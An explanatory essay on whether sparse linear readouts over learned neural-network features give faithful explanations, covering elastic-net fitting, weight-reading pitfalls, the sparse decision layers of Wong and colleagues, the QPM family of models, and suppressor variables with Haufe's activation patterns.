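# Whether Sparse Linear Readouts over Learned Features Give Faithful Explanations of Model Decisions

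## What a sparse linear readout is, and what it would mean for its weights to be reasons

A sparse linear readout is a linear model that predicts a label from a small number of features, where each feature is a number that a trained neural network computes from its input. The readout multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. Most of the weights are exactly zero, so the formula may have only ten or twenty terms, and a person can go through them one by one. A deep network that labels a photograph "quill" has no comparably short formula to inspect. The readout's short list of weighted features makes it tempting to treat the largest weights as the reasons for the label.

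Statisticians were reading regression weights this way long before anyone studied deep networks, and they know many ways the reading fails. Most of these failures carry over to learned features. New ones arise because someone has to interpret a learned feature before its weight can mean anything, and because the readout is usually a separate model from the network whose decisions people wanted to understand.

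### A linear layer on top of a network

Most deep classifiers end in a linear layer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a network as a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear "decision layer". The extractor turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called features, and the decision layer turns these into a score for each class. Their image classifier has 2,048 features and a thousand classes, so its decision layer has about two million weights. Wong and colleagues left the extractor unchanged and replaced the dense decision layer with a sparse one that uses about 20 features per class.

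The features can also be neuron activations, concept scores or sparse autoencoder latents. A neuron is a single unit of the network. A concept score is a number that a network has learned to give for a concept with a human name, such as "striped wing", and a concept bottleneck model predicts the label from these scores. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that has learned to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large dictionary of units, called latents, using only a few at a time.

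Whatever the features are, the formula is the same. If z₁, z₂ and so on are their values on one input, w₁, w₂ and so on the weights, and b a constant (the intercept), the readout's score is

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ + b

The product wⱼzⱼ is the contribution of feature j on that input. When the label is yes or no, the logistic function p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s into a probability, so the score is the logarithm of the odds.

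Suppose three features have non-zero weights of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5, and the intercept is −0.6. On some input the features take the values 1.2, 0.4 and 0. Their contributions are 2.4, −0.6 and 0, so the score is 2.4 − 0.6 + 0 − 0.6 = 1.2 and the probability of "yes" is about 0.77. The first feature raised the score and the second lowered it. The third contributed nothing despite its non-zero weight, so the weights alone are not enough to explain a single decision, and the contributions are needed too.

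### Where the zeros come from

Least squares without a penalty would give nearly every feature some weight. The elastic net, which Wong and colleagues use, adds a cost on the weights themselves. For a numerical label y and N examples it minimises

(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ [ α Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ wⱼ² ]

The left-hand part is the prediction error. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of absolute and squared weights. Setting α = 1 leaves only the sum of absolute weights (the L1 penalty, or lasso), and α = 0 leaves only the squares (ridge regression). For class labels, the package glmnet replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood and keeps the same penalty.

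*Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) gives an algorithm that shows how a weight becomes exactly zero. The algorithm updates one feature's weight at a time and holds the others fixed. It computes the weight that least squares would give the feature for whatever the others leave unexplained, moves that weight towards zero by λα (stopping at zero), and divides the result by 1 + λ(1 − α). It cycles through the features until the weights stop changing. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a feature with a least-squares weight of 0.08 ends at zero, and one with a least-squares weight of 0.50 ends at about 0.36. A zero therefore means that the feature added too little, given the others, to overcome the penalty at this λ, though it may still correlate strongly with the label.

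The penalties treat similar features differently. Given k identical copies of a feature, the squared penalty gives each copy 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. The L1 penalty is the same however the copies share the weight, and among near-copies it tends to leave the weight on one and set the others to zero. Friedman and colleagues show how much the results can differ on leukaemia data with 72 samples and 3,571 genes, where the lasso selects at most 72 genes and ridge regression gives all 3,571 a non-zero weight. The person who fits the readout therefore partly chooses the number of reasons, by setting α and then picking a λ that puts the model somewhere between all-zero and dense.

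### Two limits on reading a weight

A weight's size depends on the units of its feature. If every value of a feature becomes ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size gives the same contributions and predictions. A penalty on weight size makes this worse, because a feature with large values needs only a small weight and so is penalised less. glmnet therefore standardises all features by default before fitting, but it returns the weights in the original units, so they are again not comparable.

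scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the makers of a Python machine-learning library, has a good example. It fits the logarithm of hourly wages to a 1985 survey of 534 people. The largest raw weight, −0.117, belongs to not being a union member, while a year of work experience gets only 0.035. But union membership can only be 0 or 1, and experience varies by decades. After multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, the guide finds that age, experience and education influence the model most.

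A feature's contribution also depends on where zero is set. Wong and colleagues shift each feature to a mean of zero before they fit the readout, so a feature at its average value contributes zero, and a neuron with no activation can make a sizeable contribution.

The other limit appears when there are more than two classes. The readout then has a set of weights and a score for each class, and the probability of class k is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. Adding the same amount to one feature's weight in every class changes all the scores equally, so, as Friedman and colleagues point out, the probabilities stay the same. For example, if a feature has weights 3, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C, subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 0 and −1 without changing the readout's output on any input. But someone reading the weights class by class would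 conclude from the first set that the feature has no bearing on C, and from the second that it has no bearing on B and counts against C.

Only the differences between classes are the same in both sets, 2 between A and B and 1 between B and C. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* notes that the model can be written in terms of differences from a reference class. Otherwise, the penalty determines which set is chosen. Friedman and colleagues prove that the penalty is smallest when the class weights are shifted by subtracting their mean under ridge, their median under the lasso, and a value between the two under the elastic net. In the example, the lasso would thus give 2, 0, −1, and ridge about 1.67, −0.33, −1.33. A zero among the lasso weights means that the class is at the median for that feature, not that the class ignores it.

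### Five questions in the word "faithful"

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process of the model, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be either without the other. They also found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, only a collection of tests that different researchers had devised for their own methods. In the case of a sparse readout the word runs together at least five questions:

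1. Do the contributions add up to the readout's output?
2. Does the readout decide as the original network does, and for the same reasons?
3. Does each feature respond to what its name says?
4. Would an equally accurate readout give the same reasons?
5. Does the weight show how the feature relates to the label in the data?

### Why the sum is exact, and what researchers have done with it

The readout's score is defined as the sum of the contributions plus an intercept, so no experiment could show that they fail to add up. In this sense the list of contributions is faithful to the readout, because it correctly describes how the fitted formula gets from the features to the score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the explanation method SHAP, states the general idea: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

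The contributions add up exactly to the model's score, but not to the probability computed from it. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whom a logistic model rates at risks of 0.10 and 0.25. Each raises a feature with a weight of 1.61 by one unit, which multiplies their odds by five. Alice's risk rises to about 0.36 and Bob's to about 0.63, so only Bob crosses the 0.5 threshold for "high risk". In a study with 36 participants, Dervovic and colleagues found that even skilled people could not reliably work out what small logistic models would do from their weights. They did much better when a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, replaced the logistic curve, so that the same weight added 0.31 to anyone's risk. The logistic models' contributions were correct, but participants lacked a way to get from them to the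 risk.

Because the sum is exact, researchers have used sparse linear models to test other explanation methods. They reason that a deep network's true reasons are unknown, so an explanation can't be checked against them, whereas a linear model's are known. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this approach to test LIME, a method that explains one prediction of any classifier by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, with at most ten features used for any review. LIME recovered over 90% of those features.

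Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used a stricter test. They defined the true importance of a feature in a logistic regression as its weight times its value, on the log-odds scale, and used a similar definition for naive Bayes classifiers. They then compared LIME and SHAP scores with these true importances on 20 datasets. In some cases the rank correlation was small or negative. This need not contradict the earlier result, since finding the right ten words is easier than putting them in the right order, and the ranking of the methods also changed with the measure of similarity. One of their examples shows that a feature's true importance in this sense does not depend on the model being correct. They fit a logistic regression to the logical AND of two inputs and get equal weights of 0.422 and an intercept of 0.69. For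 the input (1, 0), the contributions are 0.422 and 0, and the model gives "true" a probability of 0.75, although AND is false for that input. The decomposition accounts for this wrong answer as well as it would for a correct one, as a faithful explanation should.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, explicitly adopt lasso models as their "benchmark for *faithfulness*", with weight times input as the explanation. In one such model, a sparse readout for handwritten digits, they raise the top-left pixel's weight by the same amount in every class until that pixel has the largest contribution on every image. Accuracy stays at 79.51%, but the score on the Pointing Game, a common test of whether the top-ranked pixel lies on the object, falls from 100% to 0%. Wang and Wang fault the test, arguing that the contributions still reflect the model's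 true mechanism and that the test measures only whether an explanation looks sensible to people.

That complaint about the test is fair, but the experiment also counts against the benchmark. By the argument about class differences, the altered readout is the same classifier as before, yet its top-ranked "reason" has moved to an empty corner. Jacovi and Goldberg list as a working assumption of the field that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Contributions read one class at a time fail that standard, but the difference in contributions between two classes meets it because the added amount cancels. So the contributions explain each class's score, but explaining why the model chose one class over another requires comparing their contributions.

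### What arithmetic cannot settle

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Their example is attention weights, which researchers accepted as explanations of language models until later tests cast doubt on them. For sparse readouts, the claim holds for the weighted sum. The other four questions are about things outside that sum, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

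An explanation is faithful to the original network if it correctly describes how that network made its decisions before anyone replaced its decision layer. Wong and colleagues write that the features in their sparse layer "entirely determine the model's behavior", which is true of the model they rebuilt. Whether the original worked the same way has to be measured, for instance by comparing the two models' labels on many inputs, then changing a feature and comparing how their outputs respond. Agreement in outputs alone can mislead. *Faithful to What?* (2025) compared neural networks for regression with linear surrogates and found surrogates that closely matched a network but missed the accuracy gains that set it apart from simpler models. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two groups of inputs may be linearly separable at one layer even though a later layer maps both to the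 same output. A readout on a middle layer could therefore base its whole decision on a distinction that the network computes but never uses. This is less of a risk for features that feed directly into the decision layer, because the original decision layer takes the same numbers as input, though it weights them differently.

The names of the features do not affect the sum. If someone relabels "striped wing" as "rainy day", every contribution stays the same, but the explanation becomes nonsense. Checking a name requires looking at which inputs raise the feature and which do not. For concept scores, it also requires checking whether the score carries information about the label beyond the concept itself, a fault known as leakage. Tests of whether people can predict a sparse layer's choices from pictures of its features also provide evidence about the names, since someone who misreads a feature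 will tend to guess wrong.

Another equally accurate readout may have different weights. When scikit-learn's guide refits its wage survey model on different portions of the data, the weights of age and experience fall into two clusters. In one, experience is positive and age negative, and in the other the signs are reversed. The guide attributes this to the strong correlation between the two. In each of the five records it prints, age equals years of education plus years of experience plus six, and the averages over the whole survey fit the same sum almost perfectly. One of these weights can therefore rise and another fall with hardly any effect on the model's predictions. Someone who saw only one fit could be confident about the effect of age without knowing that another fit might reverse its sign.

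A weight is true to the data if it describes how a feature is related to the label in the world, regardless of how a particular model uses that feature. In the guide's first fit, age has a weight of −0.031, although older people in the survey earn more. These two facts are consistent, because a weight describes the effect of a feature when all the others stay constant, while a plot of wages against age lets the others vary. But hardly anyone in the survey could be a year older with the same schooling and experience, so the negative weight describes a comparison that applies to almost no one. A feature unrelated to the label can even get a large weight by cancelling noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Even when a weight matches a real association, the feature may not be the cause. Education has a weight of 0.055 in the wage model, but years of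 schooling may partly stand in for an aptitude that the survey did not record. In that case, paying for more schooling would raise wages by less than the weight suggests.

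## Image and text classifiers refitted with a sparse final layer

Wong and colleagues built their sparse decision layers for debugging, to help designers find unexpected behaviour, such as a skin-lesion detector's dependence on artefacts in the photographs. They did not try to describe a network's whole decision process. They tested the layers on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and on versions of the language model BERT that classify text. They also tested in several ways whether people can use the features and weights, and their results are the strongest early support for reading such weights as reasons.

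### Fitting a new layer to a frozen network

To fit the new layer, Wong and colleagues run every training example through the unchanged network and record the features that reach the final layer, 2,048 for an image and 768 for a text. They rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then fit a sequence of 100 elastic-net models that predict the labels from these features. The penalty starts just strong enough to hold every weight at zero and ends a thousand times weaker. They then compare the models on a held-out tenth of the training data and keep the sparsest one whose accuracy is within 5% of the best.

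The existing package, glmnet, was too slow for fitting the sparse layer. It took nearly 13 hours on the features of 50,000 small images, so Wong and colleagues wrote a solver for graphics cards that did the same job in 33 minutes. Their solver took about six hours on all of ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes.

The paper states the mix of the two penalties, α = 0.99, only for this speed comparison. The released code, *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers* (Wong and Santurkar, 2021), sets α to 0.99 by default, and the commands it lists for the paper's experiments do not change that value. The solver's documentation, *glm saga* (Wong, Santurkar and Madry), gives 0.8 and 0.99 as typical values. The main experiments therefore very probably used a penalty close to a pure lasso, which tends to keep only one of two strongly correlated features.

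### How much accuracy the largest weights carry

On ImageNet, the dense layer classified 74.03% of test images correctly using 2,048 features per class, and the sparse layer classified 72.24% correctly using about 20 to 30. Classifiers for toxic comments needed fewer than ten features. For insults, the sparse layer scored 77.14%, higher than the dense layer's 72.72%.

A short list of features is therefore enough to classify well. Another way to get a short explanation is to keep the dense layer and read only its largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested this by measuring the accuracy of the dense and sparse layers with only the k features of largest absolute weight, and again with only the remaining features. The table gives some of the results in per cent. Places-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of scene, and SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) contains sentences with positive or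 negative sentiment.

| Task | k | Dense, all | Sparse, all | Dense, top k | Sparse, top k | Dense, rest | Sparse, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.03 | 72.24 | 58.46 | 69.78 | 55.22 | 10.84 |
| Places-10 | 10 | 83.30 | 77.40 | 83.60 | 77.40 | 81.20 | 10.00 |
| SST | 5 | 91.51 | 90.37 | 53.10 | 90.37 | 91.28 | 50.92 |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.33 | 82.47 | 55.35 | 82.33 | 57.87 | 50.00 |
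| Threats (debiased model) | 5 | 77.49 | 68.96 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

The dense and sparse layers differ most on sentiment. The dense layer's five largest weights alone give close to chance accuracy, and the layer does just as well without them, so those five features do not explain the model's decisions. The sparse layer's five largest weights account for all of its accuracy.

On Places-10, the dense layer's top ten features did as well as all 2,048 and better than the sparse layer, which lost almost six points in the refit. Truncating the dense layer would therefore have been the better way to get a short, accurate model. But the other 2,038 features reach 81.20% on their own, so the top ten are sufficient without being necessary. The sparse layer drops to chance without its top ten, partly because the fit set nearly all its other weights to zero.

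Accuracy may overstate some of the dense layer's failures. Half the comments in each test set are toxic, so an accuracy of exactly 50.00% suggests that the shortened model gave every comment the same label. That can happen when the few remaining contributions are too small to outweigh the intercept, even if they still rank toxic comments above harmless ones. Refitting the intercept for the shortened model would test this explanation.

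Sparsity also does not guarantee that the few largest weights are enough to classify accurately. Wong and colleagues fitted twelve comment classifiers, one for each combination of six kinds of toxicity and two language models. In three of them, the top five features of the sparse layer gave an accuracy of 50.00%, while the full sparse layer reached between 67% and 72%.

### Putting names to neurons

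Wong and colleagues used two existing tools to find out what each neuron responds to. The first is LIME, which they applied to a neuron's value instead of the model's output. For text, they ran LIME on every validation sentence, averaged each word's weight over the sentences containing it, and drew the top words as a word cloud. For images, they took the photograph that activates the neuron most and used LIME to mark the patches responsible. The second tool, feature visualisation, adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible.

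The sparse layer's features looked sensible. Its top three for positive sentiment all responded to positive words, while the dense layer's second-ranked feature responded to negative ones. For the class "quill", the pictures of the sparse layer's features appeared to show a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background.

Both tools have weaknesses. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that visualisations of ordinary image networks are often hard to make out, so their main figures show a network with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Such networks have more recognisable features, but this one is about 12 points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary one. LIME is an approximation, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found that it is sometimes a poor one. Both tools also focus on what activates a neuron most strongly. A neuron that responds strongly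 to feathers may respond moderately to a dozen unrelated things, and those moderate responses also enter the sum.

### Whether people can predict the model

Wong and colleagues tested the explanations on people with a simulation study, in which participants try to predict what a model will do. They used the adversarially trained network with a sparse layer that had an average of 39.18 features per class and an accuracy of 57.65%. For each of 100 classes, they made ten tasks per model. An annotator saw pictures of five features the layer uses for the class, each with its weight on a scale of 0 to 100, but not the name of the class. The annotator chose which of three photographs best matched the patterns. The right answer was the photograph the model gave the highest probability for the class.

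Annotators were right in 63.02% of tasks for the sparse layer and 35.61% for the dense layer, compared with 33.33% expected from guessing. Because the annotators did not know the class, Wong and colleagues conclude that the sparse layer reflects "the model's internal reasoning process".

The result shows that the pictures give information about what the sparse model favours. But the dense layer was bound to do worse, because five features are an eighth of those the sparse layer uses for a class and only a tiny fraction of the dense layer's 2,048. Its worse result therefore does not mean that its individual neurons are harder to recognise.

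The photographs were also far apart in the model's ranking. One came from the top 0.01% of test images for the class, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th. An annotator could succeed by guessing from the pictures what sort of object the model was detecting and choosing the photograph most like it. Wong and colleagues partly address this by reporting that annotators still chose the right photograph in 57.33% of the sparse tasks when it came from a different class, against 72.22% when it came from the target class. That rules out success by recognising the class alone, but a photograph with a very high score for "quill" probably looks somewhat like a quill whatever its label. Annotators also always saw the pictures and weights together, so the study cannot show whether the weights helped them.

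The study also scored each group's predictions against the model whose features that group saw, so people shown the sparse layer's features predicted the sparse layer's outputs. Nobody used those features to predict the original network's outputs, which a test of faithfulness to that network would require.

### Changing words, photographs and features

Other experiments made a change and recorded its effect on the label. Wong and colleagues took a sentence with a positive rating, picked a random feature whose word cloud contained one of the sentence's words, and replaced that word with one from the feature's opposite cloud. Replacing "likable" with "irritating" in a comment on a marquis lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps changed the label in 73.1% of cases for the sparse layer and 52.2% for the dense one.

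Almost any sentiment classifier would react to "irritating", so the 73.1% alone is weak evidence about the chosen feature, and the 21-point gap is better evidence. A dense layer gives some weight to nearly every feature, including many whose clouds mix positive and negative words, so choosing among them at random often produces a useless replacement. The sparse layer's clouds more reliably show which words affect its predictions.

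For images, annotators looked at photographs from two classes that share a feature and described any pattern they had in common. They found a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. Some patterns were in the background, such as chain-link fences for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Wong and colleagues show examples in which pasting fences or water into photographs of other things changed the sparse layer's prediction to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", and sometimes changed the dense layer's prediction too, but they don't report how often this happened.

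They also looked for single features behind the sparse layer's mistakes. For each feature, they subtracted its contribution to the true class's score from its contribution to the predicted class's score. This difference stays the same if the feature's weight is shifted by the same amount for every class. Setting the feature with the largest difference to zero corrected over 30% of the errors on ImageNet, and 26% (5,673 images) for the adversarially trained network. Because each score is a sum of feature contributions, removing a feature puts the true class ahead of the predicted one whenever the feature's difference is larger than the gap between their scores, so these figures measure how often one feature decides an error.

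The experiment also tested whether people could see why a feature had responded. Annotators saw a misclassified photograph and pictures of two features, without any labels. One feature was behind the error, and the other was chosen at random as a control. Annotators judged the feature behind the error to be present in the photograph 70.70% of the time, compared with 16.63% for the random feature. In the remaining three tenths of cases, the picture of the feature behind the error did not help them see what had gone wrong. The comparison is still the study's best evidence that the pictures match what the neurons respond to, at least for strong responses in the adversarially trained network.

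### Whether the new weights explain the old network

Most of these results are about the refitted model. Wong and colleagues fitted the sparse layer to the dataset's labels, not to the original network's answers, and two classifiers with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. On ImageNet, the dense layer is wrong on 25.97% of images and the sparse layer on 27.76%. These error rates alone guarantee that the layers agree on only 46.27% of images, which is the agreement if their errors never overlap. The true figure is probably much higher because both layers use the same features, but Wong and colleagues do not report it. Fitting the sparse layer to the original network's scores would have been more direct, since the remaining error would measure how much of the network's behaviour the sparse layer misses.

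The "dense" layer in some published comparisons may not be the network's original final layer. In Wong and Santurkar's released code, the function that loads the fitted models uses the last one in the sequence as the dense layer. That model has little or no penalty, but it is also a refit. If the published comparisons used it, some of them are between two refitted layers.

The toxic-comment models provide the clearest attempt to apply a finding from the sparse layer to the standard model. An earlier study had found that one of them, Toxic-BERT, treats mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues saw this in the sparse layer, where such words made up 27% of the word clouds for toxic features, compared with only 7.5% in the dense layer's top ten features. A second model, Debiased-BERT, was trained to remove this bias. (The released code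 loads a RoBERTa model, a variant of BERT, under this heading.) In its sparse layer, the identity words instead made up 43% of the word clouds for non-toxic features.

This suggested that a mention of a religion might make an insult look harmless. Wong and colleagues took toxic sentences that the sparse model had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. The sparse model called 74.4% of the altered sentences non-toxic, and the standard model called 62.2% of them non-toxic. The sparse layer thus helped them find a weakness that the standard model also seems to have, and that would have been hard to find among its dense weights.

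Wong and colleagues do not give some of the figures needed to judge how strong this evidence is. The standard model called 62.2% of the sentences non-toxic after the change, but it may have called some of them non-toxic before it, because the sentences were selected by the sparse model's labels. The three examples they print started just above the threshold, at 0.51 or 0.52, and fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. They also report no control word. If adding "gardening" had the same effect, the cause would be the addition of any harmless word, not religion. Testing the standard model on each sentence with no addition, with "christianity" and with a neutral word would have resolved most of these doubts.

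Someone who uses the sparse model itself does not need it to agree with the original. The listed weights then determine its decisions, but accuracy falls by 1.79 points on ImageNet or 5.9 on Places-10.

### Retraining the features for five per class

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) of Leibniz University Hannover took the same approach with far fewer features per class. Their SLDD-Model uses about five features per class from a pool of 50, and it kept 97% to 100% of the dense model's accuracy on four benchmarks. *Q-SENN* (2023) describes the procedure. The researchers first train a network with an extra loss term that discourages its features from responding to the same region of an image. They then select 50 features and use the solver of Wong and colleagues to find a layer with about five non-zero weights per class. Finally, they fix this layer and retrain the rest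 of the network so that the features adapt to it.

Q-SENN restricts the weights to a few values and repeats the selection. *QPM* (2025) solves an optimisation problem that assigns exactly five features to each class, with every weight either 1 or 0. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) compares its model with its predecessors on ResNet-50 and finds it the most accurate on all three datasets below. CUB is a dataset of bird species. Structural grounding measures whether classes with nearly the same features also resemble each other in human descriptions of the birds.

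| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy | Car models accuracy | Structural grounding (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 34.0 |
| Solver of Wong and colleagues, about 5 features per class | 58.0 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| SLDD-Model | 72.7 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 74.3 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 74.2 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 47.9 |
| CHiQPM | 75.3 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.0 |

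Limiting each class to five features lowers ImageNet accuracy by 18 points when only the older solver is used, but by less than one point in CHiQPM. Most of the recovery must come from changing the features, because the SLDD-Model uses the same older solver for its final layer and still reaches 72.7%. Changing the features produces a new network, and its short explanations do not describe the original ResNet-50.

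The short explanations are easy to compare between classes. In one CHiQPM with three features per class, the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird share two features and differ in the third, which appears to respond to a red eye. Because the weights are all 1, the shared features cancel exactly, and only the third can separate the two birds. But CHiQPM's optimisation imposes this structure by requiring many pairs of similar classes to share all but one feature, and training then adjusts the features to fit.

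That training can also make the deciding feature's name inaccurate. Norrenbrock and colleagues note that ordinary training pushes almost entirely on the one feature that separates two similar classes. In a small example, the push on that feature was roughly 4,000 times as strong as on the shared features. A feature that starts out detecting a red eye can therefore come to respond to anything else typical of the Bronzed Cowbird. They added a loss term that spreads the push over all the features of the correct class. On CUB, the features' agreement with human annotations rose from 3.0 to 3.8 on their alignment measure, and accuracy stayed at 85.3%.

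Because the weights are only 0 or 1, how well the layer explains a decision depends almost entirely on what the features mean. In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) apply the same kind of layer to DINOv2, a large image model that they leave frozen, with a small trainable network in between. Their model is more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2's features. They also measure how much of each feature's activation falls on the bird rather than the background, which they call "Plausibility". The name is apt, because a feature can activate only on the bird and still respond to something other than what its label suggests. The measure was inspired by the Pointing Game, and Wang and Wang's objection to that test applies here too.

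With so few features, mixed meanings are likely. If 50 features serve ImageNet's thousand classes at five features per class, each feature serves 100 classes on average. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found in *MonoQPM* that QPM's features were polysemantic in every architecture they tested, meaning that one feature responds to several unrelated things. They grouped the images that activate a feature by which of the network's internal units were switched on at the same time. They treated each group as a separate concept and assigned each class only the concepts that its own images show.

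To check the method against a known answer, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained QPMs on a mixture of birds and cars, which should share hardly any visual concepts. Some features responded to both. Such a feature has no single correct name, so an explanation that gave it one would mislead people about some of its classes. The method separated the birds from the cars in all of these features without being told which was which. Splitting the features also improved predictions on ordinary data. The researchers had the models output a set of possible classes large enough to contain the right one 88% of the time. On ImageNet, the sets from the split model were 66% as large as those from the original QPM, because features no longer raised the scores of classes unrelated to the image.

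## Suppressor variables: a feature with no signal and a large weight

Splitting a mixed feature into separate concepts, as MonoQPM does, helps when a feature has the wrong name, but a weight can mislead even when every feature is named correctly. A suppressor variable, for example, has no relation to the label but can still get a large weight because it cancels noise in other features.

### A two-feature example

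Suppose a readout has to predict a label y from two features. One contains the signal s, which equals the label, mixed with a disturbance d. The other contains only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d,  y = s

Let s and d be independent, with means of zero and variances of 1 and 4. The best readout on x₁ alone has a weight of 0.2 and explains 20% of the variance in the label y. x₂ alone explains none of it, because it is uncorrelated with y. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a readout on both features with weights 1 and −1 predicts y perfectly and explains all of the variance.

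Someone who reads the weights as measuring how each feature relates to the label would conclude that x₂ matters as much as x₁ and counts against a high label. Standardising the features hardly changes this, since the weights become 2.24 and −2. The contributions on single inputs are also misleading, as two inputs with the same label, s = 1, show. If d = 3, the contributions are 4 and −3, and x₂ looks like strong evidence against a high label. If d = −3, they are −2 and 3, and x₂ looks like the only evidence for a high label.

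*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a reading that is ordinary at seventy may be unusual at thirty. A good model therefore corrects each reading for the patient's age by giving age a negative weight. A doctor who saw that weight might think that aging protects against the disease, although the disease is equally common at every age.

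The weight of −1 accurately describes the fitted formula. If someone raises x₂ by one unit and leaves x₁ alone, the output falls by one. It is a mistake to treat the weight as a claim about the label. The change it describes also never happens in these data. When d rises by one unit, both features rise, their contributions change by +1 and −1, and the output does not change. Haufe and colleagues use a nearly identical example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

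This distinction matters when an auditor removes a suspicious feature. With both features, the output is s and doesn't depend on d. If the auditor deletes x₂ and refits the readout, the output becomes 0.2(s + d), and 80% of its variance comes from d. In the medical version, deleting age would make the model's predictions depend on age. Haufe and colleagues warn that a non-zero weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model does not prove that the model discriminates by it. The model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features.

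### Definitions since 1941

The term "suppressor variable" goes back to Horst (1941). *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) reports that Horst meant a variable that is uncorrelated with the outcome, correlates with another predictor, and increases the variance that the regression explains. The feature x₂ meets all three conditions. Later definitions were broader. Darlington (1968) required a negative weight in a regression where no predictor is negatively correlated with the outcome. Conger (1974), in *A Revised Definition for Suppressor Variables*, included any variable that raises another variable's regression weight when it enters the model, as x₂ raises the weight of x₁ from 0.2 to 1.

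Friedman and Wall held each predictor's correlation with the outcome fixed, varied the correlation between the predictors, and plotted the weights and the explained variance. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022) point out in *Supsim* that the regions of these graphs correspond to the situations that earlier researchers had defined separately.

With two standardised features, the weights depend on only three correlations. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (2019) gives the formulas:

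β₁ = (r_y1 − r_y2 r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),  β₂ = (r_y2 − r_y1 r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r_y1 and r_y2 are the features' correlations with the label, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For a suppressor in Horst's sense, r_y2 is zero, so β₂ = −r₁₂β₁. With only two features, the suppressor's standardised weight therefore can't be larger in magnitude than the other feature's.

This limit disappears when several features contain the same disturbance. Suppose ten features each equal s + d plus independent noise of variance 1, and an eleventh equals d. The best readout spreads its positive weight over the ten and uses the eleventh to cancel their combined disturbance. The eleventh gets ten times the weight of any other feature, with the opposite sign, and about eight times the weight after standardising. Ranking the features by the size of their weights would therefore put the one with no signal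 first. A readout on a network's neurons could resemble this case, because many neurons may respond to the same lighting or background.

### From weights to activation patterns

Suppression became a practical concern in neuroscience when researchers began to train linear classifiers on brain recordings and map the weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that these maps can show large weights where there is no signal and small weights where there is signal. A surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. The same weights may still be right for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because the device only has to extract the signal accurately.

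In one of their examples, two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between them. The channels share correlated noise. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. That ratio partly reflects units, since the second channel varies much less. After standardising, the second channel's weight is about 0.43 times the first's, which is still large for a channel with no information about the class on its own.

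Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern. A classifier's weights form what they call a backward model, which goes from the data to the signal. A forward model goes the other way and describes how strongly the signal appears in each feature. To get from one to the other, take the readout's output ŝ = Σₖ wₖxₖ and regress each feature on it separately. The slope for feature j is

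aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ) = Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) wₖ / Var(ŝ)

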